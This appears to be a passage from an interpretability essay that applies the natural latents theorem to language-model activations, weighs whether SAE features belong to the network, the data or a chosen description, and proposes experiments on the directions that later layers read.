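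The theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's hidden variables both satisfy mediation. If Alice's also satisfies redundancy, it must be a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses. Mediation requires Bob's variable to contain all the information shared between X₁ and X₂, and this includes Alice's variable because it can be read from either observable.

Redundancy is also necessary for this guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable, since the two are trivially independent once either is known. Alice's variable is therefore sure to be a function of Bob's only if it is a function of each observable. When both agents have natural latents, each variable is a function of the other.

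We can apply the theorem to a language model by letting X₁ be the first half of a text and X₂ the second half, with probabilities taken from the model's own predictions. The first half can affect the second only through the activations the model computes from the first half, across all layers, so these activations satisfy mediation. If each half alone is enough to tell which language the text is in, the activations must determine the language too. The same holds for any network that makes the same predictions, whatever its architecture.

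### Limits of natural latents

The theorem guarantees only that the text's language is some function of the activations. That function could be complicated, and two networks could store the variable along unrelated directions. We might then say that the variable "this text is in French" belongs to the world and that the direction for it belongs to the network. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that any later component uses the variable as a unit.

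Natural latents don't always exist, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge. The two halves of a text share a topic, a style and perhaps an author as well as a language, so knowing the language doesn't make them independent. A variable that included everything they share would satisfy mediation, but one half of the text might not be enough to determine it. The theorem allows small errors in both conditions, but it assumes that the agents make identical predictions about the observables, which two real networks never do.

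The world view also depends on a distribution. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes the median result of each batch. If every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the two medians differ less than 2% of the time, so the median is nearly redundant. If all coins were fair, the medians would differ about half the time. So whether the median satisfies redundancy depends on the population of coins. For text, a natural latent would similarly depend on the collection of texts. For example, the language of a text would not be informative in a corpus written entirely in French.

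The network also need not use every feature of the world. The random-transformer results suggest that a natural latent could pass through a network without being used.

### The case for features as useful descriptions

Statisticians debated whether hidden variables are real long before SAEs existed. Factor analysis explains many observed quantities, such as scores on school tests, by a few hidden factors, such as verbal ability. It has the same rotation problem as the Gaussian cloud. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes a 1984 warning by the statistician Brian Everitt against treating named factors as real things. Everitt wrote that saying verbal ability is what certain tests have in common is "nothing more than a shorthand for the observations of the correlations". He also thought such variables could be extremely helpful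 to a scientist with a theory to express.

SAE latents could be helpful in the same sense. Suppose a network processes blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. One dictionary has a latent for each of the four combinations, and another has latents for blue, red, square and circle. Suppose also that colour and shape affect the output separately, so that blue raises a score by 2 and square raises it by 1. The first dictionary assigns 3 to "blue square", and the second assigns 2 to "blue" and 1 to "square". Both dictionaries describe these inputs perfectly.

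Which set of latents is better depends on its use. Someone checking whether the network treats colours differently would want latents for colour alone. Someone who wants the shortest description of each input would prefer latents for combinations, because only one is active at a time. The right level of detail also depends on the use. A single latent for dogs may be enough to filter pet photographs, but a study of breeds needs one for labradors.

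A comment on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* suggests defining concepts in general less by the statistics of a set and more by what someone can do with them. For example, many different sound waves count as the word "stop", but this grouping doesn't explain why the word is useful. It is useful because other people react to it.

Some descriptions are still better than others. Once someone has chosen a purpose, experiments can show which dictionary serves it best. New inputs can also distinguish dictionaries that seemed equivalent. If the network receives its first blue triangle after earlier receiving red ones, the dictionary with separate colours and shapes can describe it using existing latents, while the other dictionary needs a new one. If the prediction from the separate latents is correct, that is a reason to prefer them regardless of anyone's purpose.

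### Whether later layers read particular directions

Much of the disagreement depends on what later layers do with an activation. In a narrow sense, they respond to particular directions, because each neuron in the next layer multiplies the activation by its own row of weights, and that row is the same on every dataset.

This alone doesn't give us features, because if an activation has 4,000 dimensions and the next layer has 16,000 neurons, that layer can have up to 16,000 such directions. It matters more whether many neurons and attention heads share a much smaller number of directions, or each combine only a few directions from a common set. If hundreds of components in different layers depended on the same direction in a similar way, that would be a strong reason to call it a feature of the network, and we could find it without choosing a corpus.

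The formula for V1 neurons suggests a test for outputs further downstream. A researcher could take activations from one kind of text, add small amounts of Gaussian noise, and find the linear weights that best predict the resulting changes in an output, then repeat the procedure with activations from another kind of text. If the output depends on a single direction, both sets of weights should point along it, whatever the covariance of the noise.

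If the weights turn, the network might still be using fixed features. In the function y = x₁(1 + x₂), with independent Gaussian inputs, the best linear weights are

(1 + E[x₂], E[x₁]).

When both means are zero, the weights point along (1, 0). If the mean of x₁ rises to 1, they point along (1, 1), a turn of 45 degrees, but the unit still combines the same two inputs in the same way. The researcher should therefore also check whether the weights from all kinds of text stay within a small shared subspace, and whether one simple function of that subspace fits all of them.

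Such a test would give SAEs something like the outside standard that the auditory nerve provides for filters fitted to sounds. If latents from a mixed corpus lay much closer to the directions that later layers read than latents from a specialised corpus did, the mixed corpus would be better for finding this network's features. If latents from the training data were consistently the closest, there would be a measurable reason to give the training distribution special standing.

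| Finding | What features would most plausibly belong to |
|---|---|
| Later components share the same directions on all kinds of input, including unusual ones | The network |
| Later components share definite directions on each kind of input, but these differ between kinds | The network with a distribution |
| Networks with very different architectures and weights carry the same variables on the same texts | The data or the world |
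| Several different dictionaries predict every output and intervention equally well | A description chosen for a purpose |

These findings could hold for different features in the same network. The language of a text might be a variable that any good predictor of text has to represent, while a feature for the tokens that mark a chat turn might exist only because of one model's training. Two features that share a dimension might be readable on ordinary text but not on a list of random words.

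The comparison between architectures should again include networks with random weights. Only agreement that depends on training would suggest that the networks have learned to track something in the data.

The hardest tests for competing dictionaries are interventions that change one latent at a time and new combinations of familiar inputs. The colour-and-shape example moves from one category to the other when a new combination appears. If two dictionaries still made the same correct predictions on every such test, no experiment on the network could favour either, and a researcher could choose whichever was more useful.
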